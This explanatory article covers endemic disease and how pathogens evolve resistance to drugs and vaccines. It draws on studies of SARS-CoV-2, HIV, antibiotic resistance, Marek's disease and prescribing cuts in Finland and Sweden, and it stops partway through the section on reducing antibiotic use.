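# Endemic disease management and pathogens that evolve against countermeasures

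## What does it mean for a disease to become endemic?

An endemic disease is constantly present in a population and sustained by transmission within it. Malaria is endemic in much of tropical Africa, and common colds are endemic nearly everywhere. An endemic disease can be mild or severe. A few have disappeared after long campaigns, but most persist, and health services manage them for decades with countermeasures such as drugs, vaccines, tests, masks, and handwashing. Many of the microbes that cause these diseases evolve in the meantime, so a drug that cured nearly everyone in one decade may fail in the next.

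The glossary of *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines an epidemic as more cases than expected in a given area or group during a particular period. A pandemic is an epidemic that spans several countries or continents and usually affects a substantial share of the people there. Both definitions depend on how many cases are expected, so ten thousand cases in a week may be an epidemic in a disease's first winter but normal in its fifth, even if the illness itself has not changed.

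Public health distinguishes between the control, elimination and eradication of a disease. The standard definitions come from a 1997 workshop, which Dowdle summarizes in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and continuing the effort that keeps it there. Elimination means reducing cases or infections to zero in a defined area, also with continued effort, as some countries have done with measles. Eradication means a permanent reduction to zero worldwide, after which the effort can stop. Dowdle's example is smallpox.

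A disease is much easier to eradicate when a tool exists that interrupts transmission, a practical test can find the infections that matter, and the microbe depends on humans to survive. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, meets these conditions poorly. It spreads easily, immunity to it fades, and it can infect a range of animals from which it could return to people. Dowdle warns, however, that a disease that looks impossible to eradicate today may not look that way once someone invents a better tool.

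### Why infection settles at a level

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. When nobody is immune, it is called R0. If R0 is 3, the first case leads to three more, those three lead to nine, and so on. But each infection also removes someone, at least for a while, from the pool of people who can catch the disease. Once only a third of the population is still susceptible, two of the three people whom a case would have infected are protected, so each case produces just one more. In general, infections hold steady when the susceptible share of the population equals 1/R0. They rise when the share is higher, which uses up susceptible people, and fall when it is lower, which gives the pool time to refill.

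Whether a disease becomes endemic depends a lot on how the supply of susceptible people is replenished. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* compares the two basic cases. When immunity lasts for life, the simulated epidemic peaks and then dies away (in real populations, births supply new susceptible people, which is how measles persisted before vaccination). When immunity wanes, the infection settles at a lasting level, which is higher the faster people lose their protection.

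The level is easy to work out. At the balance point a person is susceptible for a fraction 1/R0 of the time, on average, and so spends the remaining 1 − 1/R0 either infected or immune. Each infection accounts for a fixed number of those days: the days infectious plus the days of immunity that follow. Dividing one by the other gives

infections per person per year = 365 × (1 − 1/R0) / (days infectious + days immune)

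With an R0 of 3, people spend on average two-thirds of the year, about 243 days, infected or immune. If an infection lasts 7 days and the immunity that follows lasts 365, each infection accounts for 372 days, so people are infected about 0.65 times a year (243/372), or once every eighteen months. Two years of immunity would halve the rate to about 0.33.

The formula is a rearrangement of the equilibrium that *Endemic means change as SARS-CoV-2 evolves* (Otto, MacPherson and Colijn, 2023) derives for COVID-19. The paper's typical values are more pessimistic, with an R0 of about 2, an infectious period of five days, and only about four months before a person can catch the virus again. These values give 1.46 infections per person per year. This R0 describes a population in which everyone has already been exposed to the virus or vaccinated and has since lost protection against infection. Such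 people may still pass on less virus than people who had never been exposed to it.

| R0 | Days infectious | Days immune | Infections per person per year | Share infected on any day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 365 | 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 730 | 0.33 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 7 | 365 | 0.82 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 182 | 1.29 | 2.5% |
| 2.1 (Otto and colleagues) | 5 | 125 | 1.46 | 2.0% |

Doubling R0 from 3 to 6 raises infections by only a quarter, because a more transmissible virus leaves fewer people it can infect. Halving the period of immunity nearly doubles them. Otto and colleagues conclude that a variant that is better at infecting immune people, and remains so in later infections, raises the long-run level of infection almost in proportion to that advantage. If people instead build up immunity specific to the variant, it causes a wave and infections then return to their old level. Both kinds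 of variant can spread at exactly the same speed at first, so early growth is a poor guide to the long-run level of infection.

*Reinfection-Driven Accumulation of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, a 2026 study of blood donors in the Austrian state of Salzburg, followed 204 people for 36 months after an earlier infection. Ninety-seven percent were reinfected at least once, and half at least twice. That is at least about 0.5 reinfections per person per year, which is within the table's range. The comparison is rough because the three years included the large Omicron waves, when infection was far from a settled level.

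The formula omits vaccination, severity and evolution, and it treats everyone as equally exposed and equally likely to pass the infection on. It also assumes that immunity ends abruptly, after a set time on average, whereas real protection fades gradually. *Modelling immunity gaps to quantify infection resurgences* finds that gradual fading combined with seasons can produce alternating high and low years. Townsend, Hassler and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonality of endemic COVID-19*, likewise expect the virus to persist with distinct surges. The formula gives a long-run average, and the actual numbers rise and fall around it.

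This is partly why experts disagree about when COVID-19 became endemic. Otto and colleagues already used the word in 2023. CDC's *Respiratory Virus Activity* counts SARS-CoV-2 among the endemic respiratory viruses for the year from July 2024 to June 2025. Yet in AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Find COVID-19 Shifting Toward an Endemic Phase* (April 2026), Stefan Pöhlmann of the German Primate Center still said only that the change might be under way, with regional outbreaks at different times replacing worldwide waves. No specific number of cases marks the point at which a disease becomes endemic. The end of the official emergency in 2023 was an administrative decision and doesn't show whether COVID-19 had become endemic.

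### A steady level can be a heavy one

Suppose the disease in the first row of the table circulates in a country of ten million people. It causes a steady 6.5 million or so infections a year, or about 18,000 a day. If it kills one in every thousand people it infects, 6,500 people die of it every year, indefinitely, even though no week has more recorded cases than expected.

The CDC classified the virus that causes COVID-19 under endemic activity for the year to June 2025. The agency estimates that COVID-19 led to 290,000 to 450,000 hospitalizations and 34,000 to 53,000 deaths in the United States that year, according to AONL's *CDC releases COVID-19, RSV death rates*. Among people aged 75 and over, more than 900 in every 100,000 went to hospital with it.

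Aris Katzourakis, who studies the evolution of viruses at the University of Oxford, wrote in *Nature* in January 2022 that epidemiologists call an infection endemic when its overall rates are static, because the share of people who can get sick balances the basic reproduction number. *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means* (Mendoza, Hartigan-Go and colleagues, 2022) reports his argument. Politicians in several countries had begun to use "endemic" as a reason to relax, but a static rate can be high and the disease severe. Malaria killed an estimated 627,000 people in 2020 and tuberculosis 1.5 million, and both are endemic in many countries.

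*Antigenic evolution will lead to new SARS-CoV-2 variants with unpredictable severity* (Markov, Katzourakis and Stilianakis, 2022) argues that pathogens don't necessarily evolve to become milder. Evolution favours variants that infect more people. Killing the host affects a virus's spread only if it cuts transmission short, and in COVID-19, influenza and HIV, severe illness typically comes after much of the transmission has happened. Severity is therefore mostly a by-product and can rise or fall. On this view, the relative mildness of Omicron, the variant that swept the world in early 2022, was luck. The argument removes one reason for assuming that waiting is enough, but it doesn't show that later variants will be worse, and accumulated immunity can make infections milder even if the virus itself doesn't change.

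The opposite mistake is to treat the endemic level as fixed. Otto and colleagues quote a Canadian public health officer who argued in November 2022 that masks no longer helped at the population level, since everyone would be exposed to the virus anyway. In their model, however, the level depends on what people do. Without vaccination, 2% of the population is infected at any moment. Vaccinating all year at the pace Canadians did in the autumn of 2022 would lower that to 1.16%, while the much slower pace of the following spring would lower it only to 1.94%. The model probably overstates the benefit of vaccination, because it assumes that a dose blocks infection almost completely until its effect wanes. Still, it is hard to dispute that more vaccination lowers the level, so the acceptable level of an endemic disease is partly a political choice, which is Mendoza and colleagues' main point.

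### HIV, SARS-CoV-2 and resistant bacteria

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, infects immune cells and inserts its genes into their DNA. Some of those cells then lie dormant for years, forming a reservoir, where a pathogen persists out of reach of treatment and from which it can return. People who take modern drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, stay well and do not pass HIV on through sex, but if they stop, the virus usually comes back within weeks. Doctors have cured only a handful of people, nearly all through stem-cell transplants that the patients needed for cancer. For everyone else the infection is lifelong. The formula above does not fit HIV because nobody recovers into a period of immunity. The number of people living with the virus grows with new infections and shrinks only with deaths, so good treatment can make it rise. Health workers have changed how they think about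 the disease as a result. In *Four moral models of global health security*, an interview study, one emergency planner compares HIV to a skirmish with a neighbour and a new outbreak to a surprise attack.

SARS-CoV-2 persists by reinfecting people. Most people clear the virus within weeks, and their protection against severe illness outlasts their protection against reinfection. Four older coronaviruses that cause common colds already persist this way. Lavine, Bjornstad and Antia (2021), in *Immunological characteristics govern the transition of COVID-19 to endemicity*, found that children first catch these four viruses even younger than children caught measles before the vaccine. First infections alone could not spread the viruses so widely, so people on their second or later infection must be passing them on too. SARS-CoV-2 also evolves quickly. Jesse Bloom, who studies viral evolution at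 the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, says in Michigan Public's *COVID is still evolving* (2025) that it has probably evolved even faster than influenza, which surprised scientists who had expected a coronavirus to evolve slowly.

Resistant bacteria belong to many species, so they are not a single disease, and much of the time they do no harm. *Staphylococcus aureus* lives in the noses of roughly a third of healthy people, and *Escherichia coli* in nearly everyone's gut. Epidemiologists use the term "carrier" for a person who has a microbe without symptoms and can pass it on. Resistant bacteria cause illness when they get into a wound, the bladder or the blood, and the usual antibiotic then does not work. Carriage makes them very hard to get rid of, because nobody treats, or even notices, most carriers. It also means that an antibiotic prescribed for a chest infection acts on billions of bacteria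 in the patient's gut that have nothing to do with the infection.

### Mutation, selection and resistance

When a microbe multiplies, it copies its genes, sometimes making errors called mutations. Most do nothing useful, and many harm the microbe. Occasionally, one alters the part of the microbe that a drug attaches to or that antibodies recognize.

An infected wound might contain a million bacteria, one of which carries a mutation that makes it resistant to an antibiotic. Without treatment, it remains one in a million. The antibiotic kills the others, leaving the survivor without competitors. If it divides every half hour and the patient's immune system doesn't kill it, there are a million bacteria again in ten hours, nearly all of them resistant. The mutation arose by chance before the first dose, not in response to the drug. The drug changed which bacteria left descendants.

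This sorting is selection, and selection pressure is the advantage that a countermeasure gives resistant variants over susceptible ones. Resistance is a heritable change that lets a pathogen survive or multiply better in treated or vaccinated hosts. When the change helps the pathogen against immunity, biologists call it immune escape. How fast resistance evolves depends on population sizes, mutation rates and how much the mutation harms the microbe when the drug is absent.

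An earthquake, unlike an evolving pathogen, does not adapt to the defenses against it. Rebuilding can begin once the shaking stops, and a building designed to withstand a given tremor will withstand the same tremor fifty years later if someone maintains it. Similarly, climate change may bring higher floodwaters, but a levee's success in holding back earlier floods does not make the water rise. With an evolving pathogen, the more patients take an effective drug, the greater the advantage of any variant that survives it, so the drug can lose its effectiveness through use. Drug developers then have to supply another, which starts to lose effectiveness in turn. This need to keep replacing countermeasures is the countermeasure treadmill. Its speed varies enormously from one pathogen to another, and between drugs and vaccines.

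## How do pathogens evolve against drugs and vaccines?

Pathogens evolve resistance partly through mutation and selection. Microbes also acquire it by exchanging genes, and later mutations may repair any harm it causes them. How resistance evolves also depends heavily on how many changes a pathogen needs at once.

### Resistant mutants come first

In the example of the infected wound, one bacterium was already resistant before the first dose. In the early 1940s, biologists still disagreed about whether resistance arises before exposure. When an experimenter adds a bacterial virus to a cloudy culture of *E. coli*, the bacteria die and the culture clears within hours. Hours or days later, it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria. Félix d'Herelle and many others believed that contact with the virus had made these bacteria resistant. Others, such as Macfarlane Burnet, believed that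 the bacteria had mutated earlier and that the virus had only killed the rest. Testing the survivors could not show which view was right, because their offspring would be resistant either way.

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, realized that the number of survivors would vary more between cultures if resistance came from mutations during growth than if the virus induced it. They started many small cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria, let them grow, and then added the virus. If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, so all the cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If mutations happen during growth, the number depends on when they happen. A bacterium that mutates ten divisions before the end leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while one that mutates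 just before the end leaves one or two, so a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest.

The results resembled slot machine payouts, with many zeros and a few very large numbers. In one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria and 17 had exactly one, but four had more than 200. The average was 28.6. If every bacterium had had an equal chance of surviving, nearly all the cultures would have had between about 13 and 45 survivors, and none would have had zero. Luria and Delbrück also tested whether their counting method caused the variation by taking repeated samples from a single culture. Those counts differed only as much as chance sampling predicts.

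The fraction of cultures with no resistant bacteria also gives the mutation rate. If mutations occur at random and average *m* per culture, a fraction e^(−m) of the cultures will have none. Here the fraction was one-third, so *m* was 1.1. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, which works out at roughly three mutations to resistance per billion bacteria per division.

Luria and Delbrück claimed that resistance mutations arise before exposure only for the bacterium and virus they studied. Esther and Joshua Lederberg later found similar results for resistance to many antibiotics, according to the review *What is mutation?*, which adds that starvation and other stresses can raise bacterial mutation rates. *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) notes that the choice of strain was partly lucky. About half of bacteria have CRISPR, an immune system that stores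 fragments of viral DNA and passes them on to offspring, so these bacteria can acquire heritable resistance from contact with a virus. The strain in the experiment had no working version of it. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the classic experiment doesn't rule out such inheritance of acquired traits. But for most drug resistance, the mutations still arise before exposure, so a large enough population of microbes may contain mutants resistant to a drug that no patient has yet taken.

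### Gene transfer, selection and cost

At three mutations per billion divisions, a bacterium would gain two such resistances in the same division about once in 10¹⁷ divisions. Yet in 1956 microbiologists in Japan isolated a strain of *Shigella flexneri*, which causes dysentery, that resisted four drugs: streptomycin, tetracycline, chloramphenicol and sulfonamides. *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* (Tagliabue and Rappuoli, 2018) describes this as the first report of multiple resistance. Japanese researchers soon found that such strains could transfer all four resistances to other gut bacteria at once. Bacteria can pick up genes from other bacteria, even other species, often on small loops of DNA called plasmids. An antibiotic's effect on harmless gut bacteria matters partly because resistance that spreads among these bacteria can later move to a species that causes disease.

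Viruses also mix their genes through recombination. Each HIV particle carries two copies of the viral genome. If two different viruses infect the same cell, a new particle may carry one copy from each, as *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* explains. When that particle infects its next cell, the enzyme that copies the genome can switch between the two copies and produce a mosaic of both. In laboratory systems, it switches up to about ten times per replication cycle, according to *Turning up the volume on mutational pressure*.

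How fast a resistant variant spreads depends on how much better it does in treated hosts and on what share of hosts are treated. Joice and Lipsitch (2013) note in *Targeting Imperfect Vaccines against Drug-Resistance Determinants* that even a modest advantage in vaccinated hosts can matter a lot when most hosts are vaccinated. If a variant does 10% better in vaccinated people and 80% of people are vaccinated, its average advantage is 8%. A variant that does twice as well in people taking an antibiotic has an average advantage of only 2% if one person in fifty is taking it.

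Resistance often has a price. The part of the microbe that changed was usually working well before, so many resistant variants multiply more slowly than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. This disadvantage is the fitness cost. In an untreated patient, new mutants keep appearing while selection keeps removing them, and the two processes balance when

share of mutants = mutation rate / fitness cost

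A harmful mutation's expected frequency is roughly its mutation rate divided by its fitness cost, a relation that *Within-patient mutation frequencies reveal fitness costs of CpG dinucleotides* applies to HIV. Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, uses rough values of 5 in 100,000 for the mutation rate and 5% for the fitness cost, which would make one virus in a thousand (0.1%) resistant to a given drug before treatment begins. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* detected some resistance mutations in pre-treatment samples from four of five patients, in 0.02% to 0.12% of the virus, a range that includes this estimate. It did not find several of the most important mutations, perhaps because they have a higher fitness cost or because the method could not detect them at such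 low levels.

If resistance slows a pathogen's growth, susceptible strains may return once doctors stop using the drug. But further mutations elsewhere in the genome, called compensatory mutations, can restore much of the lost speed without undoing the resistance. A variant with these mutations has little or no disadvantage against susceptible strains when the drug is gone, so resistance can long outlast the drug's use.

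### The arithmetic of combination therapy

Combination therapy, in which a patient takes two or more drugs together, forces the pathogen to resist all of them at once. Suppose that in an untreated person HIV infects 10 million new cells a day, and that it makes copying errors at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per site. The expected numbers of new cells a day with given mutations are

one mutation: 10⁷ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 300

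two mutations: 10⁷ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 0.009

three mutations: 10⁷ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

Each individual mutation appears hundreds of times a day, a given pair about once in four months, and a given triple about once in ten thousand years. A drug that one mutation can defeat is therefore likely to fail when used alone. Pennings cites seven studies of women who took a single dose of nevirapine during labour to protect their babies from HIV. Weeks later, on average 44% of the women had detectable virus resistant to the drug.

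The inputs are uncertain. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) uses the same mutation rate but estimates about 100 million newly infected cells a day, ten times as many. *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1* (Zanini, Puller and colleagues, 2017) reports a lower mutation rate in patients, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per site per day. Any particular change is rarer, because each site can change in three ways. *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* (Cuevas, Geller and colleagues, 2015) reports a rate more than a hundred times higher in patients' cells, 4.1 × 10⁻³. But it attributes 98% of those mutations to human enzymes that alter the viral genes, and much of the altered virus is too damaged to reach the blood. The remaining 2% comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, not far from the usual figure.

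| New infected cells a day | Mutation rate per site | A given single mutation | A given pair | A given triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 a day | once in 4 months | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 million (Perelson and Ribeiro) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 a day | once in 11 days | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 million | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 a day | once in 100 days | once in 27,000 years |

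Three drugs look safe in every row, unlike two. The calculations still underestimate the risk of resistance to two drugs, because they count only viruses that gain all their mutations in one step. A virus with one mutation can persist and later gain another. In the model of *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection*, which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, about one virus in a thousand carries one resistance mutation before treatment, one in a million carries two, and one in a billion carries three. *Current Perspectives on HIV-1 Antiretroviral Drug Resistance* puts the total number of infected cells at 10 to 100 million. On these figures, between 10 and 100 cells would contain virus resistant to a given pair of drugs before treatment began.

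### How HIV got past three drugs

Even treatment with three drugs did not completely stop HIV from evolving resistance. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a trial in which 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them had resistant virus. If the virus had needed three mutations at once, all 79 should have had resistance to all three drugs, but only eight did. Another 36 had resistance to two drugs, and 35 had resistance only to lamivudine. Pennings reports the same pattern among 4,306 British patients who started treatment between 1996 and 2003. After two years, 13% had resistance, but only 1% had resistance to three classes of drug.

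A virus resistant to one drug can multiply only if the other two are too weak to hold it back. This can happen after a missed dose, because drugs leave the body at different speeds and the longest-lasting one may briefly be the only one left. A virus resistant to that drug can then multiply, and a larger population has more chances to produce the next mutation. Drugs also reach some tissues better than others, so even if the patient never misses a dose, one drug may be acting nearly alone in places such as parts of the brain.

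Feder and colleagues point out that the drug that fails first may be the one that lasts longest or reaches furthest into the body. In that case, the remedy is to improve the drugs taken with it. Another group in the trial took the same two other drugs with a form of lopinavir, which lasts longer and penetrates better than nelfinavir. Resistance appeared in 6% of these patients, compared with 24% of those who took nelfinavir.

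It remains unclear how much missed doses and uneven drug penetration each contribute to resistance. Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients under each explanation. With missed doses, mutations appeared one at a time and in the right order, but nearly all the resistance came in the first year, whereas real patients continued to develop it for many years. Uneven penetration produced resistance over many years, but only to lamivudine.

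Pennings explains the effect of longer interruptions differently. When a patient stops treatment, the virus returns to its original level in about four weeks, and new mutants appear as it grows. Restarting the drugs then selects for the resistant ones. This would explain why, in one trial, patients who stopped their longest-lasting drug several days before the others had no fewer resistance mutations than patients who stopped everything together. Pennings also thinks that combinations work partly because they keep the viral population small, which gives it fewer chances to mutate. This is a simpler explanation than the triple-mutation argument.

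Recombination weakens the protection further. If two viruses, each resistant to a different drug, infect the same cell, their descendants can inherit both mutations. A plasmid with several resistance genes can make a bacterium resistant to a whole combination at once. Combinations are still worth using, and newer HIV drugs have made resistance much rarer. But the table's figure of ten thousand years applies only if all three drugs are present at full strength everywhere the virus multiplies.

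### Why vaccines usually last longer

*Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) compares how long resistance took to appear after various drugs and vaccines were introduced. Resistance to a drug commonly appears within five to ten years. In British hospitals, most *Staphylococcus aureus* was resistant to penicillin six years after the drug arrived. Most human vaccines, however, have continued to protect people for decades, and smallpox disappeared without evolving a strain that could spread between vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read concede that some of their dates are debatable. They also note that both drugs and vaccines went on saving lives long after resistance was first detected.

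Kennedy and Read attribute the difference between drugs and vaccines to when vaccines act and how many targets they have. Bacteria evolving more readily than viruses doesn't explain it, since influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval. Measles virus also mutates no more slowly than usual, yet its vaccine has remained effective.

Doctors usually prescribe a drug once a patient has symptoms. By then the pathogen is numerous and varied, and it may already be spreading to other people. Even a slightly resistant variant survives a little longer in the treated patient, so it has more time to spread. Vaccination, by contrast, prepares the immune system to attack while the pathogen is still scarce. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Vaccinated people who catch whooping cough are 85% less likely to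 pass it on.

The best evidence that timing matters comes from zidovudine, an HIV drug. The virus routinely evolves resistance in patients who take zidovudine alone, but when health workers took it after accidental exposure to HIV, it cut their risk of infection fivefold. If resistant strains are already circulating, however, widespread preventive use helps them spread.

A vaccine can also prompt the body to make antibodies against many sites on several proteins, whereas a drug often blocks one step in a microbe's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A pathogen therefore needs many changes to escape one person's immunity, much as it does to escape combination therapy, and those changes may not help it in the next person. Measles virus and poliovirus readily escape a single type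 of antibody in the laboratory, but neither has escaped its vaccine.

One weakness of the comparison is that it includes only vaccines that exist. HIV, hepatitis C and malaria vary so much that vaccines against them have been very hard to make, so the successful vaccines may have stayed effective partly because they target less variable pathogens. Kennedy and Read reply that early action and many targets could also explain such a bias. Even if they are right, the record is a poor guide to how long a vaccine against a more variable pathogen would last. They also warn against complacency about newer vaccines with few targets.

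### The exceptions

Kennedy and Read count three human vaccines that pathogens have evolved against, and argue that each lacked at least one of the two advantages. Protection from the hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on a single site of nine amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Any one of several mutations can change that site enough for the virus to escape. Researchers found such mutants in vaccinated people in Italy shortly after the vaccine was introduced. The vaccine has still greatly reduced the disease.

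Newer whooping cough vaccines contain fewer of the bacterium's proteins than the older ones, and they may not prevent infection. After countries switched to them, strains without pertactin, one of the proteins in the newer vaccines, became more common in several places at once. These strains were also more common in vaccinated patients than in unvaccinated ones.

Pneumococcus, a leading cause of pneumonia and meningitis, comes in many serotypes, which differ in the sugar coat around the bacterium. The first conjugate vaccine for children covered seven of them. One of the seven escaped by recombination, replacing its coat genes with those of a serotype the vaccine didn't cover. A single such event removes all the targets on the coat at once, so it didn't matter how many antibodies the vaccine produced against them.

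But much of the change came from serotype replacement. As the vaccine suppressed the serotypes it covered, other existing serotypes took their place. In 2017, Kennedy and Read treated replacement separately from vaccine resistance because the vaccine was still working against its intended targets, and neither early action nor more targets on the same coat would have prevented the replacement. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020), they counted replacement as a form of vaccine resistance and added a third protective feature, that the vaccine should cover every serotype in circulation. The earlier distinction is still useful to manufacturers, who can deal with replacement by adding serotypes, as they did in the next version of the vaccine, which covers thirteen.

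### Marek's disease and leaky vaccines

Marek's disease, a cancer-causing viral infection of chickens, is the best-documented case of a pathogen evolving to overcome vaccines. Since 1970 poultry farmers have used "leaky" vaccines, which prevent the disease but don't stop the virus from infecting birds, multiplying and spreading. Before the 1950s the virus caused mild paralysis and seldom killed, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird.

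A very lethal strain normally limits its own spread, because dead hosts stop transmitting it. A leaky vaccine could remove that limit by keeping infected hosts alive. Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, tested this idea in birds with five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two most lethal killed all of them within ten days, before they had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus each day but survived for weeks, so with the most lethal strain, vaccination increased the total virus shed per infection by several orders of magnitude.

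The researchers then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two most lethal strains did not spread from unvaccinated infected birds to any of their companions, but when the infected birds had been vaccinated, all the companions caught the virus and died. A third strain, which killed slightly more slowly, spread even from unvaccinated birds, so only the two most lethal strains depended on vaccination to spread. In commercial chickens, the most lethal strain also passed between vaccinated birds, which it would have to do to persist on a modern farm.

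Read and colleagues caution that their experiment shows vaccination can keep lethal strains in circulation, but not that it caused them to evolve. Over the same decades, flocks became more crowded and genetically uniform, and the lifespan of broilers halved, which also favours a virus that acts quickly. They also stress that vaccination has greatly reduced losses from the disease.

*Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* describes an experiment with a contrasting result, and argues that a leaky vaccine often lowers the dose of virus that a bird passes on. Unvaccinated birds that caught the virus from vaccinated companions were less likely to become ill and shed less virus than birds that caught it from unvaccinated ones, according to the review *Livestock disease resilience*. The review concludes that there is still no direct evidence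 of vaccines driving a pathogen to become more virulent. The two experiments are compatible, because a vaccine that keeps the host alive can increase transmission of a strain that would otherwise die with its host, but may lead to smaller doses and milder disease if the strain would spread anyway.

Whether any of this applies to people depends on what keeps human pathogens from becoming more lethal. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, note that the original theory relied heavily on one trade-off between transmission, death and recovery, and they consider other limits on transmission. This objection is strong for COVID-19, influenza and HIV. Markov and colleagues argue that death comes too late in these infections to prevent much transmission. If so, a vaccine that keeps people alive does little to help a more lethal strain spread.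 Read and colleagues leave open whether human vaccines favour more lethal strains, and add that most of those in wide use block transmission.

### Influenza and SARS-CoV-2

Influenza is a harder case for Kennedy and Read's theory than the exceptions they discuss. The virus changes so steadily that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine, but it would do so without any vaccine, because immunity from past infections already favours variants that can reinfect people. It escapes this immunity even though infection exposes the immune system to all its proteins, which should provide plenty of targets. The number of targets therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how freely a virus can change them also matters. In experiments that Kennedy and Read cite, the surface proteins of measles virus tolerated fewer changes than those of influenza.

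SARS-CoV-2 offered a fairer test, because Kennedy and Read wrote about it in November 2020, before vaccination campaigns began. They warned that many candidate vaccines used only the spike protein, so a virus that escaped one might escape several. They proposed using samples from the trials to measure how many sites each vaccine's antibodies recognized and how much virus vaccinated people carried when infected. The trials could also show whether the virus differed genetically between vaccinated patients and those given a placebo.

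About a year later Omicron appeared, with more than thirty changes in spike, and readily infected people who had been vaccinated or previously infected. This fits the theory reasonably well, since the vaccines presented one protein and reduced transmission only partly and temporarily. It is much less clear that vaccination selected for Omicron, because scientists first detected the variant in southern Africa, where more people had immunity from infection than from vaccines.

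Omicron escaped many of the antibodies that block infection, but protection against severe illness held up much better. This was partly because T cells, which kill infected cells, recognize fragments from all over the spike protein, and Omicron left most of those fragments unchanged. Escaping the T cells as well would have required far more changes.

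## Can the evolution of resistance be slowed or steered?

Resistance spreads by selection, so changing how people use a drug should change how long it stays effective. Doctors can prescribe the drug less often, adjust the dose or the length of treatment, or alternate it with other drugs. Researchers can also try to predict how the pathogen will evolve. All of these ideas are plausible in theory, and health services adopted some of them decades before anyone tested them properly.

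### Using a drug less

If resistance has a fitness cost, resistant strains should become less common when doctors prescribe the drug less. Finland tried this in the early 1990s, when erythromycin resistance was rising among group A streptococci, the bacteria that cause strep throat. New national recommendations called for fewer prescriptions of macrolides, the family of antibiotics that includes erythromycin. Macrolide use fell from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992 and stayed near that level. In *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*, Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues (1997) reported that resistance fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996, based on more than 39,000 samples.

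The ratio of resistant to susceptible samples roughly halved between 1992 and 1996, from one to five to one to eleven. The study had no comparison region where prescribing stayed the same, so ordinary turnover of strains may explain part of the fall.

Martin Sundqvist, Gunnar Kahlmeter and colleagues ran a stricter test in Sweden. From October 2004 to September 2006, doctors in Kronoberg County cut their use of trimethoprim, a common drug for bladder infections, by 85%, while doctors in a neighbouring county did not. At the Finnish pace, a resistance level of 20% would have dropped to about 15% in those two years. But *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reports that resistance fell only slightly in Kronoberg and rose slightly in the neighbouring county. STRAMA, Sweden's expert network on antibiotic resistance, concluded in its statement *Ingen hejdad resistensutveckling mot antibiotika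 trots minskad förbrukning av läkemedel* (2007) that the effect was too small to help doctors treat patients.

The size of the cut doesn't explain the difference. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* suggests that reversing resistance takes a reduction of at least 50%, but Finland succeeded with 43% and Kronoberg failed with 85%. A better explanation starts from what a resistant strain gains and loses:

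net advantage = (share of people treated × benefit of resistance in treated people) − fitness cost

Prescribing less reduces the benefit of resistance but not its fitness cost. In the earlier example of an antibiotic that one person in fifty takes, the resistant strain had an average benefit of 2%. An 85% cut in use reduces that benefit to 0.3%. With a fitness cost of 1%, the strain goes from gaining 1% with each round of transmission to losing 0.7%, so resistance declines. With a fitness cost of 0.1%, the strain still gains 0.2%, so resistance keeps rising, but more slowly. The Kronoberg researchers found no detectable fitness cost, according to One Health Trust (2010).

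Other drugs can also favor a resistant strain if it resists them too. Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, examined 320 trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* samples from Kronoberg. Of these, 78% also resisted ampicillin, so treatment with ampicillin favored most of the trimethoprim-resistant bacteria. In addition, 26% of the samples, including some of the ampicillin-resistant ones, resisted nalidixic acid, a relative of ciprofloxacin. Ciprofloxacin was one of the drugs doctors had prescribed more often in place of trimethoprim.

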